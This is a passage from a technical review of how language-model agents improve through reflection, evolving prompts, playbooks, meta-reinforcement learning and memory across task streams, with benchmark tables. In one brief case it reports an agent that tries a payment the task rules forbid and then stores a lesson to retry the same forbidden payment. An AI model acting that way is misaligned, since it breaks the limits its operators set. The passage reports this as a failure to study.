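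| Problem | One answer | GPT-4 judges | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | Same question, up to 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-judgement lowered the score in three of the four areas, mostly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colorings. At that rate, it would have revised about 15 of its 16 correct first answers, and the later answers were usually worse.

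Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from making many guesses and having a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This holds in three areas, but detailed feedback can help in Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised the score to 87 per cent, compared with 60 for saying only whether the answer was right and 68 for repeated asking. Extra guesses could not lower the score because the final grading used the same checking program, which many real tasks lack.

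These results don't necessarily contradict the 90 per cent success rate that GPT-4.1 achieved on the Game of 24 when it rated its own steps. Song and colleagues, who reported that figure, counted a puzzle as solved if any of 50 attempts was right, so misjudging a correct answer did not lower the model's score. In the other experiment, GPT-4 had to settle on one answer.

Later models may have a similar weakness. *Med-REFL* (2025) cites work by Kang and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' reflections mostly confirm the first answer, and that the first attempt largely determines whether the final answer is right.

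*TR-ICRL* (Jiang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the outside check with a majority vote. For each question, the system finds similar questions without known answers and has the model answer each one eight times. It treats the most common answer as correct, tells the model whether each of its answers matched, and asks it to write feedback. All this goes into the context before the model answers the original question, and another vote decides the final answer.

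With Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 34.8 to 55.3 per cent on the AMC mathematics competition and from 7.9 to 18.8 per cent on AIME 2024. But performance declined in the later steps, and on AMC, Qwen3-8B fell below its starting level after 6 and after 10 steps. Jiang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing context, in which contradictory or noisy entries distract the model. Because the rewards come from a vote, the system also rewards an error when it is the model's most common answer.

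### Evolving prompts

A Reflexion agent's notes concern one task. Later systems reflect on many tasks and write instructions for new ones, optimising the context much as ordinary training optimises weights.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) keeps a pool of candidate prompts and each prompt's score on every validation task. In each round, it picks a prompt and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the prompt, the full record of these runs, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors, and proposes a revised prompt. The new prompt joins the pool only if it scores higher than the original on the same tasks.

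The system picks a prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task, after dropping any that another prompt matches or beats on every task. It favors prompts that lead on many tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive because it solves a problem that the others don't. With this form of exploration, the average score on four benchmarks was 61.3 per cent, against 54.9 per cent when the system always revised the current best prompt.

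GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 per cent. MIPROv2, an earlier prompt optimiser that also inserts solved examples, reached 47.8. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the weights, reached 48.9 after 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used about 3,900 on average. GRPO scored higher on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with 38 per cent against GEPA's 32. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 53.0 to 62.0 per cent.

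All this learning takes place before deployment, on tasks with known scores, and the finished prompt stays fixed during the test.

### Playbooks

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that prompt optimisers favor short, general instructions and lose useful details. Their system, ACE, stores a playbook of separate notes. Each note holds a strategy, a fact or a common mistake, along with an identifying number and counts of how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. After each task, one call to the model extracts lessons and another turns them into a few new or changed notes. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and removes near-duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole playbook.

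On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 per cent over four success measures without notes. Learning from training tasks with known answers raised the average to 59.4 with ACE and 46.4 with GEPA. ACE can also learn during the test itself, using only signals such as whether the code ran. It scored 56.1 this way, starting with an empty playbook. Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites its entire memory as it goes, scored 51.9.

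Performance again depended on the feedback. On a task of labeling terms in financial reports, the model scored 70.7 per cent without notes. When ACE learned during the test, it scored 76.7 per cent if it saw the correct answer after each question and 67.3 per cent if it didn't, since the task gives no other sign of an error. On a second financial task, which involves calculations, ACE gained 11 points even without the answers.

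*Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios et al., 2026) keeps the playbook and adds techniques from neural network training. The system reflects on several failures at once, brings back failed tasks later, and runs the same task several times so that the reflecting model can compare a success with a failure. It also logs past edits and their reasons to avoid undoing changes that worked. The reflecting model must attribute each failure to missing guidance, chance or an unsolvable task, which discourages it from adding rules in response to bad luck.

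Two small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ("Lite") and GPT-5.4 Nano ("Nano"), acted as agents, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the reflections and edits. The table shows percentage scores on new tasks after 30 rounds of learning.

| Test | Agent | Starting playbook | GEPA | ACE | Reflective context learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, normal | Lite | 78.0 | 82.7 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| AppWorld, normal | Nano | 81.5 | 76.2 | 86.9 | 89.1 |
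| AppWorld, challenge | Lite | 64.3 | 62.6 | 69.1 | 71.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | Nano | 75.8 | 66.7 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | Lite | 28.9 | 35.3 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | Nano | 40.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| RewardBench2 (ranking answers) | Lite | 75.9 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
| RewardBench2 (ranking answers) | Nano | 67.2 | 76.5 | 62.7 | 69.8 |

The full system beat a simplified version of ACE by 3.2 points on average. Many of the differences are small for tests of this size. The 1.3-point gap on BrowseComp+, for example, is two questions out of 150. In six of the eight rows, ACE with just one of the additions did better than the full system. The most reliable additions were the structured diagnosis and the repeated runs, each of which improved on ACE in seven rows.

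The systems differ in how much text they keep. GEPA's prompts are short, while ACE's playbook more than doubled the input the agent read per AppWorld task. Zhang and colleagues concede that some tasks need only a brief instruction, such as a single reusable rule for the Game of 24. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also evolves the procedure for building the context. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and its developers report that it needed 4.8 times fewer runs than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy.

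### Wrong lessons that persist

Because the reflection model reads its earlier notes, a wrong diagnosis can influence the next one. *Honest Lying* (2026) examines Reflexion agents that got stuck in 16 ALFWorld environments. None of their 121 reflections mentioned the correct target object. On four HumanEval problems, the agents kept writing nearly identical wrong diagnoses. Agents that repeated their reflections more also needed more attempts to solve a task (a correlation of 0.81), but task difficulty could cause both.

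*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives an example of how such a lesson arises. In one task, the rules forbid paying for a reservation change with a travel certificate, but the agent tries it anyway and the payment fails. It attributes the failure to the order of its steps and stores a note to reorder them and try again, still with the forbidden payment. The paper proposes separating the roles, so that different agents attempt the task, a third party writes the lesson, and every reviewer must approve it before it enters the memory.

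A large playbook seems to tolerate bad notes better than the memory of a Reflexion agent, which holds at most three notes, so a single bad one makes up a third or more of it. Zhang and colleagues added harmful reflections while ACE learned the financial labeling task with correct answers. Accuracy was 78.3 per cent without harmful reflections, 76.1 when every fifth reflection was harmful, and 66.7 when all of them were, below the 70.7 the model scored without notes.

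### Notes that lose detail

When a language model repeatedly rewrites its whole memory, it can discard most of it in one step. Zhang and colleagues observed this with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld. Between steps 60 and 61, the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens to 122, and the agent's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent of an agent without notes. ACE keeps separate notes to prevent this. On the normal AppWorld tasks, it averaged 70.3 per cent with local edits and 56.9 per cent with full rewrites.

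The loss can also be gradual. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that models group unrelated attempts and turn them into overly general rules. Each update rewrites the previous one, so small errors accumulate. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the same problems its memory came from.

Losing detail is not always harmful. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows the memory of one ALFWorld agent through repeated rewriting. A note about using a desk lamp began as a record of one event and became a general rule as evidence from other objects supported it, while the details of an ordinary errand disappeared. The agent also corrected its interpretation of earlier failures to find an apple and a potato. After later searches succeeded, it attributed those failures to the effort of searching. These are selected cases from a single run, so they show that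 rewriting can work but not how often it does.

### Advice that does not transfer

The Reflexion agent's note that the lamp is on desk 1 is useless in another room. Learning for longer doesn't necessarily fix this. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* found that notes can become so specific that they hurt performance on other questions.

General rules can also be wrong for the task. On RewardBench2, where a model ranks answers in a single step, ACE lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score from 67.2 to 62.7 per cent. Vassilyev and colleagues think the step-by-step rules ACE had written from failures interfered with the model's ordinary judgement. When they let the reflecting model compare correct and incorrect rankings of the same answers, the score rose to 77.8 per cent, probably because the comparison showed which criteria separated good rankings from bad ones.

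## Training agents for reward summed over several attempts

Language models explore too little when they rely on their general training, and some of the reflections they write give bad advice. Researchers can train exploration and reflection directly by scoring a model on its total reward over a series of attempts at one task, instead of scoring each attempt separately. This is usually called meta-reinforcement learning. An outer training process, usually ordinary reinforcement learning, updates the weights to raise the total reward. Within a series, the model can improve only through its context.

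### Why a longer sum pays for exploration

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return of a single episode,

$$J_1(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. The multi-episode version draws a task at random, lets the model play $N$ episodes of it, and maximises

$$J_N(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{ep}}^{\,n}\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t^{(n)}\Big]$$

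Here $r_t^{(n)}$ is the reward at step $t$ of episode $n$, and $\gamma_{\text{ep}}$ is a second discount factor that can make later episodes count for less. The model chooses its actions with the earlier episodes in its context. When the outer process updates the weights, it also credits an action in the first episode with rewards from later episodes. Neither formula contains a bonus for exploring. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective, because the sooner the model finds out about its task, the more reward it earns in the remaining episodes.

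Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 in every episode. Exploring gives 0 in the first episode, and with probability 0.6 the agent finds an action that gives 1. If it finds nothing, it goes back to the safe action. The average reward in each later episode is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

| Episodes that count | Always safe | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
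| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 3, with $\gamma_{\text{ep}}=0.9$ | 1.355 | 1.368 |
| 3, with $\gamma_{\text{ep}}=0.6$ | 0.98 | 0.77 |

Training on one or two episodes at a time would teach the agent to play safe. Training on three teaches it to explore, because exploring then earns 0.1 more in total. With a discount of 0.6, however, playing safe is better however long the series is, since even over an endless series exploring gives 1.2 and playing safe gives 1.25. The example also assumes that the agent can see in its context what the first episode revealed. Without that record, the agent would give up 0.5 in reward by exploring and learn nothing from it.

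### Recurrent networks and the adaptive agent

The two groups that started the field in 2016 both used recurrent networks, which carry memory from step to step. At each step, the RL² network of Duan and colleagues receives the current state, its last action, the reward, and a flag that marks the end of an episode. On bandits with 10 arms and 100 pulls, its total reward averaged 83.5, compared with 82.4 for UCB1, 76.7 for Thompson sampling and 49.9 for random play.

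RL² did worse on long series. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, while UCB1 earned 457.6 and the Gittins index, a near-optimal rule that knows how the payout rates are distributed, earned 463.7. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins rule's choices, it matched the rule, so the network could represent a better strategy than the outer reinforcement learning had found. This result is an early argument for imitation, which algorithm distillation later relied on.

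They also trained an agent to find a target in small random mazes from images alone, with two episodes per maze. On new mazes, its successful trips took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it had learned to search first and then use what it remembered. Sometimes it forgot where the target was and searched again. When they let it continue for five episodes, the later trips took about 43 steps, so it did not improve beyond the two episodes it had trained on. These figures come from the best of several training runs, whose results varied greatly.

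Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, built a bandit that resembles the worked example. Nine of its 11 arms give a reward of 1, and a hidden target arm gives 5. The last arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the target. A player has five pulls. For a single pull, the informative arm is the worst choice, with an average reward of 0.55 against 1.4 for each of the others. Over five pulls, using it once and then pulling the target four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one until finding the target earns 11. The trained network, with frozen weights, pulled the informative arm once and then the target every time. Thompson sampling searched the arms one by one, even though the researchers had given it the true distribution of targets.

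The Wang group also tested the network without the reward in its input, and play fell to chance level on all their bandits. The effect of the reward is much clearer here than it was for language models writing programs.

DeepMind's adaptive agent extended the approach to a far wider range of tasks, with the aim of adapting to a new task about as fast as a person would. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes its training in XLand 2.0, a simulator that generates 3D worlds and games, some with other players. Depending on the task, the agent may need to experiment, use tools or divide the work. As in RL², the agent keeps its memory when the environment resets between attempts.

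### LaMer: language models that get three tries

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the multi-episode objective to a language model. Its method, LaMer, gives Qwen3-4B up to three episodes at a task. After a failed episode, the model writes a reflection, and the next episode starts from the same initial state with the earlier attempts and reflections in the context. Unlike Reflexion, LaMer also trains the model to write better reflections, with the outer process crediting each one with the reward of the following episode.

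In LaMer, a series of up to three episodes ends at the first success. A failure gets a reward of 0 and a success gets 10, discounted by a factor of 0.6 for each earlier episode, so succeeding in the first, second or third episode is worth 10, 6 or 3.6. The objective therefore favors solving the task once, preferably early, and unlike the worked example, it never rewards an agent for using a discovery repeatedly.

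Three of the test environments were Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), Minesweeper and WebShop, the simulated store on which Reflexion had failed. The comparison method, GiGPO, is a reinforcement learning algorithm for agents that act over many steps. LaMer also uses GiGPO, so the two differ mainly in the objective and the context. Both were trained on the same number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first try and within three tries.

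| Method | Sokoban, 1 / 3 tries | Minesweeper, 1 / 3 tries | WebShop, 1 / 3 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, no training | 6.4 / 12.1 | 5.5 / 9.8 | 2.7 / 3.5 |
| Single-episode training (GiGPO) | 41.6 / 44.1 | 52.0 / 55.1 | 73.4 / 75.2 |
| GiGPO, with earlier attempts and reflections | – / 47.9 | – / 60.4 | – / 74.0 |
| LaMer | 42.4 / 55.9 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 67.8 / 89.1 |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because the agent with single-episode training can also read its record. After three tries, LaMer leads that agent by 8 points on Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 15 on WebShop. On the first try, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on Minesweeper and WebShop, much like the exploring agent in the example, which earns nothing at first.

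Single-episode training also made the agent repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues sampled many attempts at the same task and measured how much they varied. The untrained model's attempts varied most, the GiGPO agent's varied least, and LaMer's fell in between. The untrained model almost never succeeded, so variety alone was not enough.

Reflections helped LaMer more than raw attempts did. With only reflections in the context, it solved 56.4 per cent of Sokoban tasks, 80.5 per cent of Minesweeper boards and 92.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, more than with both reflections and raw attempts. With only raw attempts, it solved 34.8 per cent of Sokoban tasks, less than ordinary reinforcement learning. The copying of earlier attempts seen in the KAIST experiments might explain this, though nobody has checked whether LaMer does the same. The reflections can contradict themselves. One printed in the paper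 recommends a Minesweeper cell first because it touches no open cell and then because it touches an open cell marked 2.

LaMer and ordinary reinforcement learning were each trained on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld and tested on two unseen kinds. LaMer solved 81.0 per cent of the tasks that involve cooling an object and 50.2 per cent of those that involve placing two objects, against 58.1 and 36.0 for ordinary reinforcement learning. The new chores are similar to the training ones, which included heating an object and placing a single one. Both methods did worse on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and Minesweeper boards with more mines, but LaMer still led by about 10 points on the hardest Sokoban puzzles and 5 on the hardest Minesweeper boards. LaMer also beat GiGPO with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, by 65.6 to 42.2 per cent on Minesweeper.

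### MAGE: aiming at the last episode

Against an opponent, early losses may be a fair price for learning how the opponent plays. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, therefore aim at the reward of the final episode. At the end of each episode $n$, the system gives the agent only the change since the previous one,

$$\mathcal{R}_n = R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$$

where $R(\tau_n)$ is the episode's own reward and $R(\tau_0)=0$. If an agent loses, wins and wins again, with rewards of −10, 10 and 10, the differences are −10, 20 and 0. Their sum is 10, the reward of the last episode.

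This works only if all the differences count equally, but MAGE discounts later episodes by a factor of 0.6 per episode. If each difference counts once, the credit for an action in the first episode is $0.4R(\tau_1)+0.24R(\tau_2)+0.36R(\tau_3)$, so the first episode still has slightly more weight than the last. (As printed, the formula counts the third difference twice, which changes the weights to 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72.) In the worked example, exploring scores 0.48 and playing safe scores 0.5 under both versions. If only the final episode counted, exploring would score 0.8 and playing safe 0.5.

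The base model is again Qwen3-4B, now with its reasoning mode on. Only reflections carry over between the three episodes. In two of the five environments, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker (a three-card game), the agent plays all three games of a series against one opponent from a varied pool and has to infer the opponent's habits. Yang and colleagues also compare an agent's results only with other results against the same kind of opponent, so that beating a weak player doesn't look like progress.

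| Training | Kuhn poker | Tic-tac-toe | ALFWorld | Sokoban | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-episode (GiGPO) | 65.6 | 41.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 | 79.7 |
| LaMer, as re-run for this comparison | 59.4 | 60.2 | 89.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 |
| MAGE | 65.6 | 67.2 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 100.0 |

These success rates are all multiples of 1/128, so each was probably measured on 128 games or tasks. MAGE's lead over GiGPO on ALFWorld would then be four tasks, while its leads on WebShop and tic-tac-toe are too large to be due to chance. Its lead over LaMer on tic-tac-toe is only nine games. Kuhn poker is a poor test for comparing the methods, because even an untrained model with a simple prompt scored 64.8.

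It is also unclear how well the figures measure the stated goal. Yang and colleagues label them as final-episode performance, but define success as solving a task at least once within a given number of episodes. An agent can score well under that definition even if its last attempt isn't its best.

The two papers report different results for summed reward. When Yang and colleagues replaced the differences with a summed reward like LaMer's, their agent improved by only about 0.8 points on WebShop, whereas in LaMer's experiments the success rate rose by 21 points from one try to three. The set-ups differ in several ways, including the reasoning mode and MAGE's penalty of −10 for failure, so neither result shows which objective is better in general.

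On tasks that differed from those in training, MAGE solved 96.1 per cent in a shifted version of WebShop, against 68.8 per cent for GiGPO. In Sokoban, it trained only on puzzles with two boxes, and solved 91.4 per cent of those with one box and 46.1 per cent of those with three, more than GiGPO in both cases. Against a tic-tac-toe opponent that simulated 1,000 games before each move instead of 100, it drew 81.2 per cent of its first games and all of its last ones, and a draw is the best possible result against perfect play.

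### MR-Search: no reward after training

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent, MR-Search, to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. After each answer, the system adds a fixed instruction to reflect on it, search for more information and answer again. The whole record stays in the context. During training, a checker compares every answer with the known one, and the model is trained to maximise the undiscounted sum of these rewards. The agent isn't told whether its answers were right, in training or in use, whereas LaMer and MAGE agents learn from the environment whether an attempt failed.

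Xiao and colleagues compared MR-Search with Search-R1, which trains the same kind of agent on single episodes, using Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Averaged over seven question sets, MR-Search answered 46.0 per cent of questions correctly with the larger model and 41.4 per cent with the smaller one, against 42.1 and 34.7 per cent for Search-R1. The paper reports these as relative gains of 9.2 and 19.3 per cent.

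Most of the gain comes from assigning credit across episodes. When the researchers rewarded each episode only for its own answer, the larger model's average was 43.8. Search-R1 scored 43.5 in that experiment, slightly more than in the main comparison. Replacing the researchers' training algorithm with PPO also lowered the average, to 42.0. Search-R1 gained little when they let it reflect and try again, but MR-Search kept improving when given more reflections than the three turns used in training.

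In one printed example, the question is when an Australian state set up a certain department. The model first answers 2015. On reflection, it checks this against a detail in the question, a merger in 2013, and changes its answer to 2002, which is correct. It keeps that answer on the next round, but its final argument is muddled, because it concludes that a department dates from 2002 after reading that the government created it in 2013.

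The training questions came from two of the seven sets. On the other five, the larger model's gains over Search-R1 were between 2.3 and 5.2 points, about the same as on the two used for training. All seven use the same search tool and the same copy of Wikipedia, so this is evidence that the gains carry over to new questions, but not that they carry over to new kinds of task. On a harder set that needs longer searches, separately trained models scored 41.3 per cent with MR-Search and 36.9 with Search-R1. Rewarding only the later episodes raised MR-Search's score to 43.2 but lowered its scores on all seven of the other sets. As with MAGE and LaMer, the best choice of which episodes to reward seems to depend on the task.

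When people use MR-Search, its context contains no reward, so it is not doing in-context reinforcement learning in the strict sense. It has learned to search further and check its answers, which makes them more likely to be correct, but it gets no feedback on whether they are.

### What limits the method

An agent trained to explore can do worse than one that plays safe if new tasks differ from its training tasks. In the worked example, if the chance of finding the better action falls from 0.6 in training to 0.3 in use, the agent gets a total reward of 1.3 over three episodes by exploring and 1.5 by playing safe. Wang and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained on two-armed bandits in which a good first arm always meant a bad second one. The networks did well by exploiting this link, but did worse than other networks when the arms were independent.

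Training against varied opponents helps, within limits. In tic-tac-toe, MAGE's success rate was 67.2 per cent when half its training opponents searched ahead, but 57.8 per cent when most of them followed simple patterns. An agent trained against a single opponent did slightly better than MAGE against that opponent, but took longer to adapt to a stronger one.

Training on long series is slow because each episode has to wait for the one before it, whereas independent episodes can run in parallel. Jiang and colleagues found that LaMer took about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning. The context also grows with every attempt. Keeping only the latest episode lowered MR-Search's scores by 0.7 to 2.8 points on seven of eight question sets, while LaMer did better with reflections alone. With very long series, the outer process may also fail to find a strategy that the network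 could learn, as happened with RL² at 500 pulls.

The objective also assumes conditions that may not hold in use. LaMer needs a success signal because it stops after a success and because its reflection prompt tells the model that the attempt failed. In WebShop, the simulator supplies this signal by checking the purchase against the request. A real store would not do this check, and after a failed attempt the customer would already have paid for the wrong item. LaMer also restarts every episode from the same state, but many real tasks allow only one attempt. For those tasks, the agent trained on single episodes was the better choice in two of the three main environments.

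## Improvement over a stream of tasks and in unfamiliar games

In most of the experiments so far, an agent tried the same task several times. In practice, an agent more often gets one chance at each of many tasks in the same setting, such as one database or code repository. Table names and file locations stay the same from task to task, so experience with one task can help with the next. Recent studies measure how much this experience helps when the weights stay frozen, and one also compares this approach with updating the weights.

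### One model, four environments, 109 tasks

For *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, researchers at Apple and the University of California, San Diego gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library, from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified
- 21 AppWorld tasks that mainly use the file system
- 22 ScienceWorld tasks that involve measuring a temperature or a melting point
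- 44 faulty queries to repair for one financial database, from the benchmark BIRD-Critic

An environment's tasks arrive one at a time in random order. The agent makes 16 parallel attempts at each task, and its score is the share that succeed. The system can add these attempts to the context only after scoring, so each score reflects experience with earlier tasks only. The agent then makes another 16 attempts, which don't count towards the score but can also be added to the context, before moving to the next task. A deployed assistant would rarely get 32 graded attempts at every task.

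A program decides which attempts stay in the context, up to a limit of 75,776 tokens. The researchers tested two rules for admitting attempts. One keeps the best-scoring attempt from each round of 16, even if it failed. The other keeps at most one attempt per task, and only if it succeeded. When the context reaches the limit, the program either drops the oldest attempts or stops adding new ones for the rest of the stream. The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over five random task orders.

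| Attempts kept | When the record is full | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Best of each round | drop the oldest | 39.4 | 66.9 | 50.3 | 28.5 | 46.3 |
| Best of each round | stop adding | 35.6 | 62.6 | 48.0 | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| One success per task | drop the oldest | 35.1 | 77.9 | 46.1 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
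| One success per task | stop adding | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| None, but with weight updates | – | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| One success per task, with weight updates | stop adding | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Keeping attempts in the context helped more than updating the weights in every environment except the database, where the two helped about equally. The effect of the admission rule depended on the environment. Admitting failed attempts lowered performance by 11 to 16 points on AppWorld and eliminated the entire gain on the database tasks. This fits the KAIST finding that a language model tends to copy the attempts in its record, whatever their scores. On xarray, admitting failed attempts was 2 to 4 points better than keeping only successes, perhaps because successes are scarce there and a failed attempt still shows where the relevant files are. A program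 uses the true scores to select what enters the record, so these gains don't show that the model itself learns from rewards.

A short record was enough for most of the gain. On xarray, with the best attempt of each round, the system that stops adding attempts once its record is full reached that limit at about the fourth task. From then on, its record covered only about three tasks, yet it solved 35.6 per cent, compared with 39.4 per cent for the system that keeps replacing old attempts and 13.4 per cent with no record.

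The weight updates use GRPO, which adjusts a small set of added parameters after each round so that better-than-average attempts become more likely. Combining GRPO with a record raised the mean under all four rules, by 1.1 to 6.3 points. The best combination reached 51.6 per cent, only 2.2 points above the same rule with frozen weights. That combination did slightly worse than frozen weights on one of the five orders, and on AppWorld it lost almost 4 points on average. Self-distillation, which trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is given extra hints, lowered the mean to 27.1 per cent on its own and had mixed effects when combined with a record.

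Part of the combined gain is in the weights and remains when the record is removed. The researchers retested one agent on the xarray tasks where it had used both methods. It solved 43.8 per cent with its new weights and the record, 32.1 per cent with its new weights alone, and 23.6 per cent with its original weights and the record. The agent had already practised on these tasks, so the figures may partly reflect memorisation.

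### How much depends on the order of the tasks

The agent without a record averaged between 27.3 and 29.6 per cent across the five task orders. It carries nothing from task to task, so this spread is due to random sampling alone. The spread is wider for agents with a record. The agent that kept one success per task and dropped the oldest averaged between 40.1 and 51.9 per cent.

This looks like an effect of task order, but each run uses a single random seed that sets both the order and the sampling of the model's outputs. Sampling luck also matters more for an agent with a record than for one without, because an early lucky success can enter the record and influence every later task.

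The ScienceWorld results give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. With one success per task and frozen weights, the record never filled up in this environment, so the two rules for a full record were never used. The two rows of the table therefore describe the same procedure on the same five orders, yet they differ by 7.1 points on average, and on one order the success rates were 24.4 and 46.0 per cent. Only chance can explain these differences. Chance also explains why stopping when full looks like the best rule overall, because dropping the oldest attempts did marginally better on the other three environments.

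Task order may still matter. The same order produced the lowest ScienceWorld score under all four rules, which would be unlikely by chance alone. But I would not put much weight on this pattern, because it was found after the fact and in only one of four environments.

 

Separating the effect of task order from chance would require running each order several times with different sampling seeds. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) runs eleven frozen model variants through one fixed sequence of tasks, which allows a fair comparison but can't show how any of them would do on another sequence.

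### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

Agents with a record finished more often and took fewer steps, even when counting steps only in successful attempts. On xarray, they searched and read the code less. On AppWorld, they soon almost stopped looking up how each app's commands work. On ScienceWorld, they surveyed their surroundings less. The last task of one stream required them to measure a substance and put it in the right box. All 16 attempts with a record succeeded, averaging fewer than two surveys each. With weight updates alone, 5 of 16 succeeded, with about five surveys each.

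On the database tasks, the agent can run trial queries before it submits an answer, but as the record grew, it increasingly submitted without running any. Adding GRPO restored the trial queries, while lookups in the other environments stayed low. GRPO also made agents inspect their results more often on AppWorld. In one example from the paper, the agent has to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. In one attempt with a record alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate instead of the correct $29.75, then submitted. AppWorld's tasks come in sets of three variants, and $31.25 is a quarter of $125, so the agent may have reused a figure from an earlier variant. With GRPO, the agent computed the share, read the requests back and then submitted.

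It is less clear that skipping the trial queries lowered the success rate. In one database task printed in the paper, every attempt failed, with or without a query, because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task never specified. In another, an agent that always ran a query solved 2 of 16 attempts, and one that never did solved 6. The researchers say that their counts don't establish what caused the gains, and they propose experiments that would force or forbid the checks.

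### CL-Bench: comparing an agent with itself

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also run each system on the same tasks with and without its accumulated state. Their benchmark, CL-Bench, has six series of tasks, each with a hidden regularity that an agent can discover only by working through the series. The normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{sl}}}$$

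where $\bar r^{\,\text{sf}}$ is the average reward with accumulated state, $\bar r^{\,\text{sl}}$ the average without it, and $r_{\max}$ the highest reward possible. It is the share of the room for improvement that the agent used.

In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure column names. It has 15 trial queries per question, and a correct answer scores the fraction of those queries left unused. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, averaged 0.551 with its history and 0.205 without. The gain of 0.346 was 43.6 per cent of the possible 0.795.

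The next table shows the average gain across all six series for the two models that Asawa and colleagues tested with several kinds of memory. Mem0 is a system that extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Model | Memory | Gain (%) | Cost of all six series ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | full history | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
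| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | own notes | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | full history | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE playbook | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | own notes | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than using systems built to manage memory. The full history did beat the notes and ACE, the playbook method that had done well on AppWorld. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history.

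All twelve systems in the full comparison gained from experience in three of the six series, which involve answering database questions, forecasting furniture sales and mapping which radio channels are in use. In the other three, which involve fixing bugs, estimating patients' survival and playing poker, systems did worse with experience in 16 of the 36 combinations of system and series. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes won an average of 0.96 big blinds per poker hand, compared with 2.64 when it played each hand without memory.

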